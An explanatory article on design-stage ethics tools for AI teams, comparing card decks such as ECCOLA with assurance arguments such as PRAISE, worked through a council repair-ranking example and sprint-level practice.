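# Ethics tools for AI development teams: card decks, assurance arguments and whether they change practice

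## What these tools are and the problem they address

Design-stage ethics tools are procedures that AI development teams use to find, discuss and record ethical problems while they can still change the design. They include checklists, card decks, workshop exercises and structured written arguments. For example, ECCOLA, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, is a deck of 21 cards with ethical questions for developers. PRAISE, from the University of York in England, is a template for arguing that using a particular AI system is ethically acceptable.

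A city council's head of housing might ask a team to build a "fair and accountable" system for ranking tenants' repair requests, and the team might not know how to turn that into tasks. Fair could mean that every housing estate waits equally long, or that the most urgent repairs come first, which would make some estates wait longer than others. It is also unclear whether the officer who followed the ranking or the team that built the system would be responsible if it ranked a report of a gas leak too low. Without answers, the team may go back to work it understands, such as importing old repair records.

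### From principles to working methods

The team has many sets of principles to consult. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PRAISE, reports that well over 80 major sets of AI principles appeared between 2014 and 2019. Most of them endorse similar values, such as transparency, justice, privacy and the avoidance of harm. There are now hundreds, according to *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* by Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), who train engineers and ethics reviewers. They point out that an engineer can know that fairness matters and still not know how to design a fair system. Participants in their early training sessions had trouble even matching a concrete problem to the relevant principle.

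The media scholar Luke Munn makes the harshest version of this complaint. According to Porter and colleagues, he calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because they leave contested words undefined and do not explain what to do when two values conflict, which is where the council team got stuck. They are isolated because they have little to do with how engineers train and work, and toothless because nobody enforces them. A better procedure can help with the first two faults, but it can do little about the third unless someone with authority insists on its use.

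Software engineering researchers at Jyväskylä reached a similar diagnosis. In *ECCOLA*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) cite their earlier finding that companies developing AI paid no more attention to ethical principles than other software companies did, and an experiment in which a professional code of ethics had little or no effect on practice. They concluded that ethics had to be built into the methods developers already follow. A method is a description of how a team carries out its work, and any mature software organisation has one, whether off the shelf or developed in-house. The ethics tools then available were mostly technical and dealt with particular machine-learning problems. For instance, the council team could use a bias metric to measure how often the ranking errs for each group of tenants, but they would still have to decide which groups to compare and whether to rank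 requests by machine at all.

Some researchers doubt that "gap" is the right word for the distance between principles and practice. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Everyone in that field wants to reduce exploitation, so a lack of commitment poorly explains what goes wrong. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people's professions and institutions shaped which concerns they recognised as ethical problems. Many of the important choices looked purely technical, such as which data should represent trafficking. Some systems treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also appear in the advertisements of consenting sex workers.

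Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is, but the point also applies to the council. If its repair crews neglected one estate for years, a system trained on the old records may learn to give repairs there low priority. The team made an ethical choice when it began the import on Monday, but saw it as a chore. If the team used an ethics tool only when somebody mentioned ethics, it would have missed that choice.

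### Cards and the agile working week

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards that developers use as prompts while they work. The cards cover eight themes, including transparency, fairness, data and accountability. Each card explains why an issue matters, suggests what to do about it and gives a practical example, with half of the card left blank for notes. The team picks the cards relevant to its current work and writes down what it discussed and did. Vakkuri and colleagues say that correct answers "are a rare breed in ethics in general", and they leave the team to decide how to respond. The deck produces awareness, discussion and a written record of choices and trade-offs.

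The group began work on ECCOLA in the second half of 2018, after trying RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics, with student teams. RESOLVEDD prompted the students to discuss ethics, but they found it detached from the rest of their work and stopped using it once it was no longer compulsory. That experience shaped much of ECCOLA's design. The group published a first paper on the deck in 2020 and a fuller article in 2021.

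Vakkuri and colleagues built the deck for agile development, which replaces one long plan with many short cycles. Scrum is a widely used version. A Scrum team works in sprints, which *The Scrum Guide* (Sutherland and Schwaber, 2020) defines as fixed-length events of one month or less that contain all the rest of the work. At the end of each sprint, the team shows its results to stakeholders and decides what to do next. The work comes from the product backlog, an ordered list of what the product needs, and one person, the product owner, is responsible for the order. The guide calls the backlog the team's "single source of work". If a developer remarks that tenants who write poor English may sink down the ranking, and everyone agrees but nobody adds an item to the backlog, the team will normally not work on the problem.

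A team can add a concern to its backlog in two common forms. A user story states in one sentence who wants to do what and why, and comes with criteria for accepting it as done. The council team might write: "As a tenant, I want to see why my request has its place in the queue, so that I can correct a mistake." The criteria could be that the explanation appears with every request and that a test group of tenants understands it. A non-functional requirement describes a quality of the whole system, such as security or speed, whereas a user story usually describes a feature. An example is "The language of a request must not affect its priority." Vakkuri and colleagues want ethics to take both forms, in words that developers understand. Somebody still has to turn a note on a card into one of these forms.

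### Assurance cases and their notation

PRAISE comes from safety engineering, where the central document is the assurance case. An assurance case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined setting. Most assurance cases concern safety, and engineers call these safety cases. Porter and colleagues instead use the assurance case to argue that a system is ethically acceptable, and illustrate this with an imaginary robo-taxi service. They posted a preprint in March 2022 and published the journal article in 2023.

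PRAISE is an argument pattern, a reusable template for building cases for particular systems. It sets the top claim (that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable in its intended context) and the main lines of support, which follow a short list of ethical principles. The team specifies the system, its purpose and the people it affects, and supplies the evidence.

Porter and colleagues draw the pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, a diagram language that engineers at York developed in the 1990s. The reference for it is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A very small case for the repair system needs only three boxes:

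- **Goal**, a rectangle holding a claim: "Equally urgent requests receive equal priority, whatever language the tenant writes in."
- **Context**, a rounded box that limits the claim: "Requests from council tenants, with urgency as the council's surveyors grade it."
- **Evidence**, a circle that GSN calls a "solution": "Report of a test that ran the same set of requests through the system in four languages."

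A solid-headed arrow runs from the goal to the evidence and means "supported by". A hollow-headed arrow runs from the goal to the context and means "in the context of". The context limits what the claim covers. If the council later opens the service to tenants of private landlords, the claim no longer covers everyone the system ranks, and the team has to make its argument again.

Larger claims need a fourth element, the strategy, which explains how a claim is split into smaller goals. GSN draws it as a parallelogram. For example, "The ranking treats tenants fairly" is too broad for any single test, so the author might split it using the strategy "Argue over each difference between requests that has nothing to do with urgency." The strategy would have three goals beneath it, one for language, one for the estate and one for whether the tenant phoned or used the app. Each goal then needs evidence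 or a further split. The notation forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

Laying an argument out like this helps critics find specific points to challenge. A tenants' association might accept the language test but still object that the surveyors' grades were skewed to begin with, or that the strategy left out disability. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts. Using the notation does not make the argument true, and readers must judge for themselves whether the support is good enough.

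The practical difference between a prompt and an argument is clearest when a team has done nothing. A team can write "discussed, no action" on an ECCOLA card and still have used the deck as its makers intended, because they leave the action to the developers. In an assurance case, a goal with nothing beneath it is visibly unfinished, and GSN has a symbol for this, a small hollow diamond under the box. Whoever writes the case has to find evidence, weaken the claim or leave the gap visible.

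All of this can start before the system is complete. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has assurance cases begin at the start of an AI project. The guidance is now under review after a change in the law. One of its sample claims for a fairness case is that the quantity a model predicts, or its measurable proxy, does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. To support that claim, the council team would have had to look hard at the old repair records before importing them.

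### Who writes the case and who checks it

Safety cases owe much of their standing in Britain to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of their installations. Parliament's regulations followed in 1992.

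*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (Health and Safety Executive, 1995) describes a regime in which the operator wrote the safety case and the Executive, as regulator, assessed it and decided whether to accept it. After November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation without an accepted case. The evaluation found signs of a substantial fall in risk, though the Executive was judging its own regime and acknowledged that other influences were at work. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Even in the method's best-known success, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of the Piper Alpha disaster and of a regulator with the power to refuse them.

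This history matters when people describe PRAISE as an audit. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators might find the pattern useful "as a review or audit tool". When a developer fills in the template, however, the result is an argument for its own product, however honest the work. An independent auditor must have had no part in building the system or writing the case, and must be able to see the evidence as well as the summary. To do the job that the Executive did offshore, the auditor must also have the power to reject the case.

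A good assurance case speeds up an auditor's work by setting out each claim next to its support, and the ICO recommends the method partly for that reason. ECCOLA's notes can also help by showing what a team discussed and when, but they seldom contain claims that the auditor can test.

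## Choosing between a card deck and an assurance argument

The choice depends mostly on who has to be satisfied with the result. If the council's developers only want to find problems in their own plans, a deck is enough to start with. If the head of housing, a tenants' association or a regulator must decide whether to accept the ranking system, they need an argument they can check. The two tools also suit different stages, so a team could sensibly use cards first and write an argument later.

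### What a team should consider

At the start, a team may not know what to build, or whether to build anything. It is too early for an assurance argument because there is no system to argue about. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes a workshop for this stage. Before the workshop, someone fills in a "concept card" for each idea, listing the data it needs and four roles: who pays, who uses it, who services it and who feels its effects. Participants then rate each idea on whether people would want it, whether the team could build it and whether they could afford it, and consider ethical concerns in the same exercise. The council team could use the workshop to compare a system that ranks every repair request with a smaller one, such as a system that flags possible gas leaks for an officer to read at once.

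Higher stakes justify more work. Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the UK's Alan Turing Institute developed one of the main alternatives to PRAISE. In *Ethical Assurance* (2021), they accept that a project with very low risk may not need an extensive assurance case. Its team can instead use the same steps to guide its reflection and write down the results.

A team's time and skills also limit its choice. A card session needs someone to pick the cards and keep the discussion moving, while an assurance argument needs people who can state a claim precisely and judge whether a test supports it. Even firms that specialise in checking AI systems struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics, governance and standards, according to the trade association techUK's summary of the UK government's roadmap for the assurance industry. An argument also takes work after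 launch, because the ICO expects it to show how the organisation will monitor the system and reassess its controls.

The last consideration is the written record, and a longer one is not always better. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave readers either a full impact assessment report or a one-page "card" summarising it (a finished document, unlike the prompt cards in a deck). Readers with the card finished their tasks faster and wrote better emails about the system. A team with a 60-page argument should therefore also write a one-page summary for people who will not read the full version.

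| | Card deck | Assurance argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | A product idea or current task | A defined system, use and setting, plus evidence such as test reports |
| **Participants** | The development team, sometimes with guests | The team, specialists, affected people and a reviewer |
| **Effort** | Short sessions, repeated as the work changes | Sustained work through the project, with updates after launch |
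| **Output** | Discussion, notes and perhaps backlog items | Claims tied to evidence, with any gaps visible |
| **Typical failure** | People talk, write a note and change nothing | The team decides first and argues afterwards, choosing claims it can already support |

Other question-based tools share the deck's weakness. For *Brokering Ethics* (2025), Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a single sheet of questions from the Open Data Institute. The sheet came with little guidance, so getting any result from it depended largely on individuals. Burr and Leslie acknowledge the danger that teams will write assurance arguments after the fact. They reply that setting out the reasoning makes a weak case easier to spot, but this only helps if the team shows the argument to somebody with a reason to look for weaknesses.

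### What other decks have people do

Several decks have people imagine someone the product affects. The *Envisioning Cards*, from the University of Washington, do this for any technology. The second edition (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) has 42 cards in five suits: stakeholders, time, values, pervasiveness (what happens when use becomes widespread) and multi-lifespan (effects that outlast a human life). Some cards now include humpback whales and oceans among the stakeholders. The deck is free to download or $21 in print. The council team might use a pervasiveness card to ask what happens once every tenant has learned which words move a request up the queue.

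In Microsoft's game Judgment Call, each player receives a stakeholder, a star rating and an ethical principle, and writes the product review that stakeholder might post. For example, a developer might write a two-star review about fairness as a tenant whose boiler request went to the bottom of the queue because she described the fault in Polish. The players then discuss the reviews and what they could change.

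Value Cards, a teaching tool that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2021, add a technical choice to the role play. One set of cards describes versions of a machine-learning model and how well each performs, another describes people with a stake in the result, and a third contains checklist questions. Students play these people and negotiate over which model to use. The council might have to choose between a model that misses few gas leaks but raises many false alarms and one that sends fewer engineers out for nothing. A player arguing as the repairs manager would probably disagree with one arguing as a tenant.

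The Moral-IT deck is closer to a risk assessment. Its cards pose questions in four suits (ethics, law, privacy and security), and the team uses an accompanying board to lay out the risks it has chosen, possible safeguards and the difficulties of putting them in place. That last step is useful because it is easy to propose impractical safeguards. The deck is now available online through the University of Nottingham's *Cards for Responsibility* (2025).

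The design company IDEO made its deck for teams working on data-driven products. IDEO's *AI & Ethics* (2019) describes four design principles and ten activities. According to IDEO's *AI Needs an Ethical Compass. This Tool Can Help*, one principle is "Data is not truth", because people create and select data and can leave things out. A team that took this card before importing the old repair records might have asked whose repairs were missing. Another principle is not to presume that AI is desirable, so a team can decide to drop the project.

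Designers have since made cards with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in mind. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast, detect or generate, along with 24 cards. Fourteen cards cover values a design should promote, and ten cover values it should protect. Designers choose two cards, use them as the axes of a chart and place their product ideas in the four quarters. The council team could choose privacy and safety, then place two versions of its system on the chart, one that uses tenants' medical details to find people at risk from a broken boiler and one that does not.

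The first version of this toolkit also had a seven-point slider on each card for designers to score their ideas. Of the 30 designers surveyed, 21 questioned the scores, and one asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed the sliders. This matters for teams that hope to use a deck as evidence, because a score from a discussion can look like a measurement when it is only an opinion.

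The *Singularity card game*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, covers newer problems such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Each card gives a scenario, the risk and possible next steps. The card on automated decisions suggests human oversight and a data protection impact assessment, among other measures. These suggestions make it easier to turn a card into a backlog item, although a team may copy them without asking whether they fit. Virginia Tech's *AI Ethics Conversation Cards* (2026) are simpler discussion prompts about generative AI. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (2026) offers a planning framework instead of a deck.

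### Ethical assurance, the Turing platform and E-LENS

Burr and Leslie describe building an ethical assurance case as a cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying. Their example is an imaginary tool that estimates how likely each arriving hospital patient is to deteriorate. The team first writes a goal, such as "The tool helps advance health equity", and narrows it to this tool's use by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting. The team then works out what must be true of the system and the project for the goal to hold, does the necessary work and collects the evidence.

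The hardest part is often the warrant, the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. Suppose the team reports that the tool passed a fairness test. Fairness has several competing definitions, so the result supports a claim of fairness only if this was the right test. The team's warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts discussed the options and chose this test. A critic can then ask who was in the group.

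Burr and Leslie kept their diagrams simpler than GSN so that people without engineering training could take part. The method became the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, free software from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York that takes a team through building a case step by step. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, users can also comment on individual claims and borrow from cases that others have made public. The two institutions acknowledge that involving many stakeholders and experts may take significant time and staff.

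The Alan Turing Institute calls the method neutral about what a team sets out to show. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses it for a technical goal, on a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors a real system) of UK airspace. The drawback of this flexibility is that a council could make a complete case by arguing only that its ranking was accurate, without addressing fairness.

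The institute's priorities are also changing. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, says in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that it wants the institute to serve national resilience, security and defence. A team worried about the platform's future can run its own copy of the software.

E-LENS, from the University of Technology Sydney, borrows more from safety engineering. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, start with what users require of a system and then ask for evidence and independent validation. To derive detailed requirements, they adapt a hazard analysis method that works backwards from losses. One of their examples goes like this:

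1. **Loss:** people can no longer get an understandable explanation of the system's choice.
2. **Hazard:** the explanation is wrong.
3. **Possible cause:** the developers generated explanations from unsuitable data.
4. **Requirement:** the data used to evaluate explanations must resemble the real inputs.
5. **Check:** testers examine the system from outside, without relying on its inner workings.

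The supplier answers a checklist built from such requirements. A validator accepts each answer or sends it back with comments, and a regulator can then reopen the matter. E-LENS therefore includes an outside check, which the Turing software leaves its users to arrange. This check requires a regulator with the time and authority to take part, and Zhou and Chen acknowledge that many countries have not fully established a regulator for AI ethics.

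Zhou and Chen define AI users narrowly, as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions. When they apply E-LENS to software that shortlists job applicants, the user is therefore the recruiter. Applicants appear in the list of stakeholders only as part of the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom. Recruiters may well want a fair shortlist, but applicants who don't get an interview have more reason to ask what "fair" means.

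### Who sets the claims

PRAISE is an example of top-down design, because Porter and colleagues fixed its main claims in advance. They took the claims from four principles, supported by transparency: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy. In bottom-up design, the people a system affects help decide what the argument must show, or the template develops from earlier cases.

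Top-down design makes it hard to leave out an awkward subject. A council that would prefer not to discuss tenants' autonomy still finds it in the template. A regulator can compare cases written in the same form, and a small team can begin without first organising a consultation. The drawback is that the template's makers have never met the tenants. Tenants might care most about a firm date for the visit, because they have to take repeated days off work if the ranking changes every morning. A team that starts from a principle of justice could easily miss this.

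Burr and Leslie think templates carry more moral weight when they come from existing cases or from discussion with stakeholders. They argue that people are more likely to trust a system if they recognise their own values in the case, or at least understand the trade-offs behind it. This depends on who takes part. The Alan Turing Institute drafted three templates for digital twins with about 45 people, all researchers or developers of such systems. They know where a technical claim is likely to fail, but they cannot speak for patients or residents. *Fair by design* (2024), which applies the method to fairness, says affected people can use the software but that it may mainly interest developers.

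Consultation also leaves work for the people who write the template. In the Alan Turing Institute's workshops on digital mental health, participants sometimes raised transparency as a way to hold organisations accountable and sometimes as something users need to give informed consent. The institute had to choose a heading for these concerns and settled on explainability. Some harms are also hidden from the people they affect. A tenant knows that her repair is late, for example, but not that the system ranked an identical request from another estate above hers.

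For most teams, it is probably best to treat fixed principles as a minimum and let affected people add and reword claims. Under this arrangement, the council would have to argue about justice regardless of what the tenants said, and the tenants could add the claim about firm dates.

### Argument patterns and design patterns

In this field, "pattern" can also mean a design pattern, the software engineering term for a reusable solution to a common problem. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collects such solutions from 205 academic sources and 69 sources from companies, governments and other organisations. It groups them into patterns for governance, the development process and the product. Each entry sets out the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, and known uses.

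One product pattern is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. A group of councils could use it to learn from each other's repair records while each kept its own. Choosing a product pattern is a decision about what to build. With an argument pattern, the councils would instead claim that tenants' personal details stay protected, and look for evidence. Their use of federated learning would support the claim, but they would still need to test whether somebody could recover details from the finished model. A team that uses a card to find a problem can look in the catalogue for a remedy, then use an argument to show that the remedy worked.

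### A start-up and a hospital supplier

Suppose three people are building an app that drafts replies to online reviews for cafés. They have money for four months. A bad reply could embarrass a café or mislead its customers, but the owner reads every draft before posting it. Nobody outside the company has asked for evidence. A full assurance case would take much of the time they have left, so they choose a card deck.

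One Friday they pick a card on misinformation, and one of the founders tests the app with a review complaining of food poisoning. The app drafts an apology and invents the detail that the café has since replaced its fridge. The founders add a requirement to their backlog: "A draft must not state facts about the café that the owner has not supplied." They also write a test that runs 200 old reviews through the app and counts the invented facts.

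A year later, a hotel chain wants to buy the app, and its lawyers ask how the company knows that the drafts are truthful. The founders now have a reason to write an assurance argument. It can be short, with one claim, a note that it covers only reviews in English, and the results of the test. They can write it in a few days because they have been running the test since that Friday.

The hospital supplier sells software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent first. If it ranks a collapsed lung too low, a patient may wait for hours. The hospital's managers and doctors must agree to the purchase, and a regulator may also want to see the evidence. The supplier therefore starts its assurance argument in the first month, while it can still decide what evidence to collect. Hospitals often use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds. If the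 supplier waited until the software was finished, it might discover that nobody had recorded which machine took each training image, and it could not then check whether the ranking works as well for these patients.

The supplier might use PRAISE to avoid overlooking a major principle, and ask a panel of patients what else the argument should cover. An afternoon with a card deck would still help. The supplier's engineers may never have thought about portable machines, but a radiographer who drew a card about who else the system affects might mention them. The supplier could then add a claim that the ranking works equally well on portable scans, and look for enough of those scans to test it.

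## Running ECCOLA through a project

A team can download the ECCOLA cards and start using them the same day, but the makers recommend holding a workshop, reading the whole deck and doing a first sort of the cards before development begins. The team then repeats a short routine in every sprint. It is harder to turn a remark from a discussion into a task that a developer can finish and someone else can check.

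### The 21 cards

Vakkuri and colleagues took the cards' content mainly from two sets of guidelines, one from the engineering association IEEE and one from an expert group advising the European Union. The table below shows how many cards each theme has. The questions in the last column, about the council's repair system, are invented rather than quoted from the cards.

| Theme | Cards | What the council's team might ask |
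|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 1 | Who besides tenants will the ranking affect? |
| Transparency | 6 | Can a tenant find out why her request is low in the queue? |
| Safety and security | 3 | What happens to reports of gas leaks if the system goes down? |
| Fairness | 2 | Do tenants who write little English wait longer? |
| Data | 2 | Which repairs are missing from the old records? |
| Agency and oversight | 2 | Can an officer overrule the ranking? |
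| Wellbeing | 2 | How does an unpredictable wait affect people who must take time off work? |
| Accountability | 3 | Who answers for a dangerous fault that the system ranked too low? |

Transparency has the most cards. Vakkuri and colleagues cite an argument that transparency is the foundation of AI ethics because people cannot make a system ethical without understanding how it works. Their table lists cards 7 to 9 under safety and security and cards 12 and 13 under data, but in the deck, card 7 is about privacy and data and card 12 is about system security. The two themes may be swapped in the table, so it is safest to record a card's name as well as its number.

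Card 3, on communication, has the usual layout. It opens with a short motivation, that openness with stakeholders can build trust. The five questions under "What to Do" cover the purpose of the system, what users learn about it, whether they know they are dealing with AI, how the team uses their feedback, and whether the general public needs information too. The practical example compares an app whose maker explains what data it collects and why with one whose maker says only that it needs the phone's camera and storage.

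A developer can answer some of these questions at her desk, such as whether the council's website mentions AI. But she can't know whether tenants understand the explanation until some of them have read it, and the card doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question.

ECCOLA's makers expect a product owner to come away with non-functional user stories, a team to come away with decisions its members have discussed, and a developer working alone to become at least more aware of what could go wrong. The lone developer can look for other points of view online, as Vakkuri and colleagues suggest, but she has no colleague to disagree with her.

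### Before the first sprint

ECCOLA's makers usually introduce it in a workshop, which companies can also run themselves. It starts with a talk on the method and, if necessary, on AI ethics. The participants then split into groups of about five and design an imaginary product in three rounds of 15 to 25 minutes, each representing a sprint. They get new requirements in every round. At a software conference in 2019, one group designed a drone to help farmers improve their harvests and another designed a system to filter immigration applications, while someone playing the customer kept adding demands. The organiser can choose the cards in advance. If the groups choose their own, the rounds need to be longer. The workshop ends with a discussion.

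When a team like the council's practises on an imaginary product, nobody has to defend work they have already done. The drawback is that dropping a feature in a workshop has no consequences. The group with the immigration system could abandon it after 20 minutes, whereas the council may have signed a contract.

Everyone who will use the cards should then read the whole deck at least once. They sort it into piles before development starts, preferably with other people who have a hand in the product:

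1. Cards for the early stages and planning.
2. Cards for the rest of development, which the team adjusts in each sprint.
3. Cards for the end of the project, if the team needs to evaluate a decision or something unexpected has happened.

The team can set aside any card that seems irrelevant. The third pile needs care, because a card that seems to belong at the end of the project may still require work at the beginning. For example, if the council's developers first read the auditability card a week before launch, they may find that nobody has been logging how the system ranked each request, so an auditor will have nothing to examine.

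Vakkuri and colleagues ask teams to write down briefly, in each iteration, why they selected some cards and considered others irrelevant. A note such as "Wellbeing: this sprint only changes the staff login page" is better than "Wellbeing: not relevant" because it gives a reason, and anyone can see when that reason stops being true.

### The routine in each sprint

The deck comes with an instruction sheet, the *Game sheet*, which sets out three steps:

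1. **Prepare.** Choose the cards for the sprint and record the choice and the reasons on a "work product sheet".
2. **Review.** Keep the cards at hand while working, and write down any action taken because of them.
3. **Evaluate.** Check that the team has taken all the actions it planned, and revise the selection of cards.

The team then holds a retrospective to discuss how well the method worked and which cards were worth the time. In one early project, two developers used about six cards per iteration on average. At ten minutes a card, that would take an hour, which is manageable for a planning meeting.

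The work product sheets only record what a team discussed and did, so the *Game sheet* overstates their value in saying that they help the team measure how trustworthy its product is. In the evaluation step, the team checks whether it did what it planned, but it can't tell whether the plan worked unless it has set a requirement that it could fail to meet.

### From a note to a requirement

Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024), in *Making ethics practical*, call the result an "ethical user story". Like other user stories, it has acceptance criteria and usually takes the form "As a [role], I can [action], so that [goal]." It adds an "ethical reference", a line naming the card or guideline behind the story. A reader who finds an odd requirement in the backlog a year later can use this reference to trace it to the discussion that produced it.

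The group tried this on a real project to build smart systems for a harbour terminal. In one story, which refers to the privacy and data card, a passenger wants to be sure that the system does not store her data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. One acceptance criterion is that data collection and storage follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but this criterion is too broad for a developer to test. Another is that the operator anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time limit, which is much better because a tester can look for records older than the limit.

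*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same project, has a weaker example. A data analyst wants to know that bought-in data are of good quality and unbiased, and the suggested criterion is that the team keeps documentation and logs of its data sources. A team could meet this criterion with well-documented but biased data. One way to avoid this problem is the "given, when, then" pattern, which Halme and colleagues also mention. It requires the writer to state a starting situation, an action and the result that must follow.

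Ethical stories can be quite technical. After two rounds of student trials, the group thought such stories had to focus on people, but it changed its mind because the harbour project also produced stories about matters such as testing and back-ups. In the group's view, a story is ethical because of the reason for writing it and its link to a framework such as ECCOLA.

To judge how well students had written their stories, the researchers used INVEST, a common checklist of six tests:

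- **Independent:** the team can build it without waiting for another story.
- **Negotiable:** it leaves room to discuss the details.
- **Valuable:** buyers or users get something from it.
- **Estimable:** the team can judge how much work it needs.
- **Small:** it is short enough to plan with some accuracy.
- **Testable:** somebody can check whether the team has met it.

The tests of independence and value suit ethical requirements badly. "The language of a request must not affect its priority" is not independent of other stories, because any change to the ranking could break it. The council's team would do better to add it as an acceptance criterion to every story that affects the ranking. A team that took the value test literally could also give a low score to the story of a tenant who reports a leak by phone, because she is not a customer. The council buys the system and its officers use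 it.

A story can also pass all six tests and still deal with a trivial problem. Halme and colleagues care about quality mainly because they assume developers are more likely to build a well-written story. They had no data on whether the harbour developers built theirs.

Students averaged about 18 minutes to write each story, and ethical stories seemed to take no longer than others. For the harbour, participants in three workshops wrote 367 notes, which eight researchers from Jyväskylä turned into 254 stories over a series of online meetings. At the students' pace, that would take one person about 76 hours. Most companies have no spare researchers, so a team should plan time for the writing as well as the discussion.

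Newer tools try to shorten this step. The RE4AI Ethical Guide, a later deck that builds on ECCOLA, has 26 interactive cards with prompts for user stories. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports that 40 computing students found the guide practical in a survey. The paper itself looks at using language models to draft and criticise ethics requirements. A model can write a user story faster than a student can, but a team that pasted in the result would skip the argument about it, which is often how people discover that they want different things.

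### One sprint with the communication card

Suppose the council's team is about to build the screen where tenants track their repair requests. A product owner and four developers meet to plan the two-week sprint, and they have invited a housing officer.

The team chooses the communication card because tenants will see the result of this sprint directly. They leave out the system security card and write, "No change to logins or stored data this sprint."

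The first design shows each tenant a priority score, such as 0.62. One question on the card is whether users get enough information to understand how the system works. The officer doubts it. She expects people to ring her office and ask whether 0.62 is good. A developer suggests showing everything, including each fact the system used and how much it counted. Another objects that some tenants would soon report a dripping tap as a flood, and that honest tenants would then drop down the queue. They agree to show the facts but not their weights. On the blank half of the card, the product owner writes:

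"Score means nothing to tenants. Show type of fault, date, medical need. Hide weights because of gaming. Downside: tenants can't challenge the weights."

The last line matters because the team has given up some transparency. If the tenants' association later complains that it cannot challenge the weights, the council can at least explain why it hid them and reconsider.

The product owner then adds a story to the backlog: "As a tenant, I can see the facts behind my request's place in the queue, so that I can correct a mistake." Its ethical reference is "ECCOLA 3, communication". When the developers estimate the work, they find the story is too large for one sprint, because online corrections need a form and a way to re-rank the request. They split it so that this sprint's version shows the facts and a phone number for corrections, and the form becomes a separate story.

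The first version has two acceptance criteria:

- Every open request shows the facts that the system used.
- Given a request with one wrong fact, when a tenant reads the screen on a phone, then she finds the mistake within two minutes. At least 16 of 20 tenants must succeed.

The team chose the figure of 16 without help from the card, and in doing so accepted that one tenant in five might miss a mistake. The officer therefore asks the team to keep the phone number on the screen even after the online form is ready.

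In the first week, a developer with the card beside her finds that many requests have no fault type because officers typed a description instead. The tenants who made those requests would see a blank line. She notes this on the card, and the product owner adds a backlog item to have an officer fill in the missing type before the system ranks the request.

At the end of the sprint, only 13 of the 20 tenants find the mistake, so the story is not done. Five of the other seven stop reading at the word "routine" because they think it means the council has already booked a visit. The team changes the wording to "No visit booked yet" and tests it on 20 different tenants in the next sprint, and 18 of them find the mistake. If the criterion had been "The explanation is clear", the developers would probably have approved the first version themselves.

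In the retrospective, the team agrees that the card was useful but that finding 20 tenants took most of a week. The product owner asks the tenants' association to set up a standing panel.

Two months after launch, the product owner looks at the first 100 corrections. Only four come from tenants who report repairs by phone and never see the screen, although these tenants make about a third of all requests. The team puts the communication card back into the next sprint and writes a story for the call handlers, who will read the facts aloud.

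### How early users changed the deck

The first version of ECCOLA would have been harder for the council's team to use. Its makers wrote it in Essence, a formal language for describing software development methods. Essence uses the term "alphas" for the things a team works on and tracks, such as requirements. The makers turned transparency, accountability and responsibility into alphas and added activities for making progress on each.

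The makers tried this version in early 2019 on a course at Jyväskylä, where 27 student teams were developing ideas for autonomous shipping. The students had read a book about Essence, but the notation still confused them, and they found the language too academic and struggled to apply it. After a week, the makers collected the cards, read the notes and handed out a revised deck. They did the same a week later.

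ECCOLA's developers added practical examples, cut the jargon twice and removed the academic references, which no team reported using. They numbered the cards and wrote the game sheet after realising that people could not use the deck without being taught. After the course, they dropped the Essence notation altogether but kept the card format, which had worked.

The makers also changed how teams were supposed to use the deck. At first, teams had to repeat ECCOLA's fixed process in full in every iteration. The students saw it as an extra process added to their work, and many ignored the instructions and used only the cards that seemed helpful. The makers accepted this and made the deck modular, so that choosing cards became part of the method.

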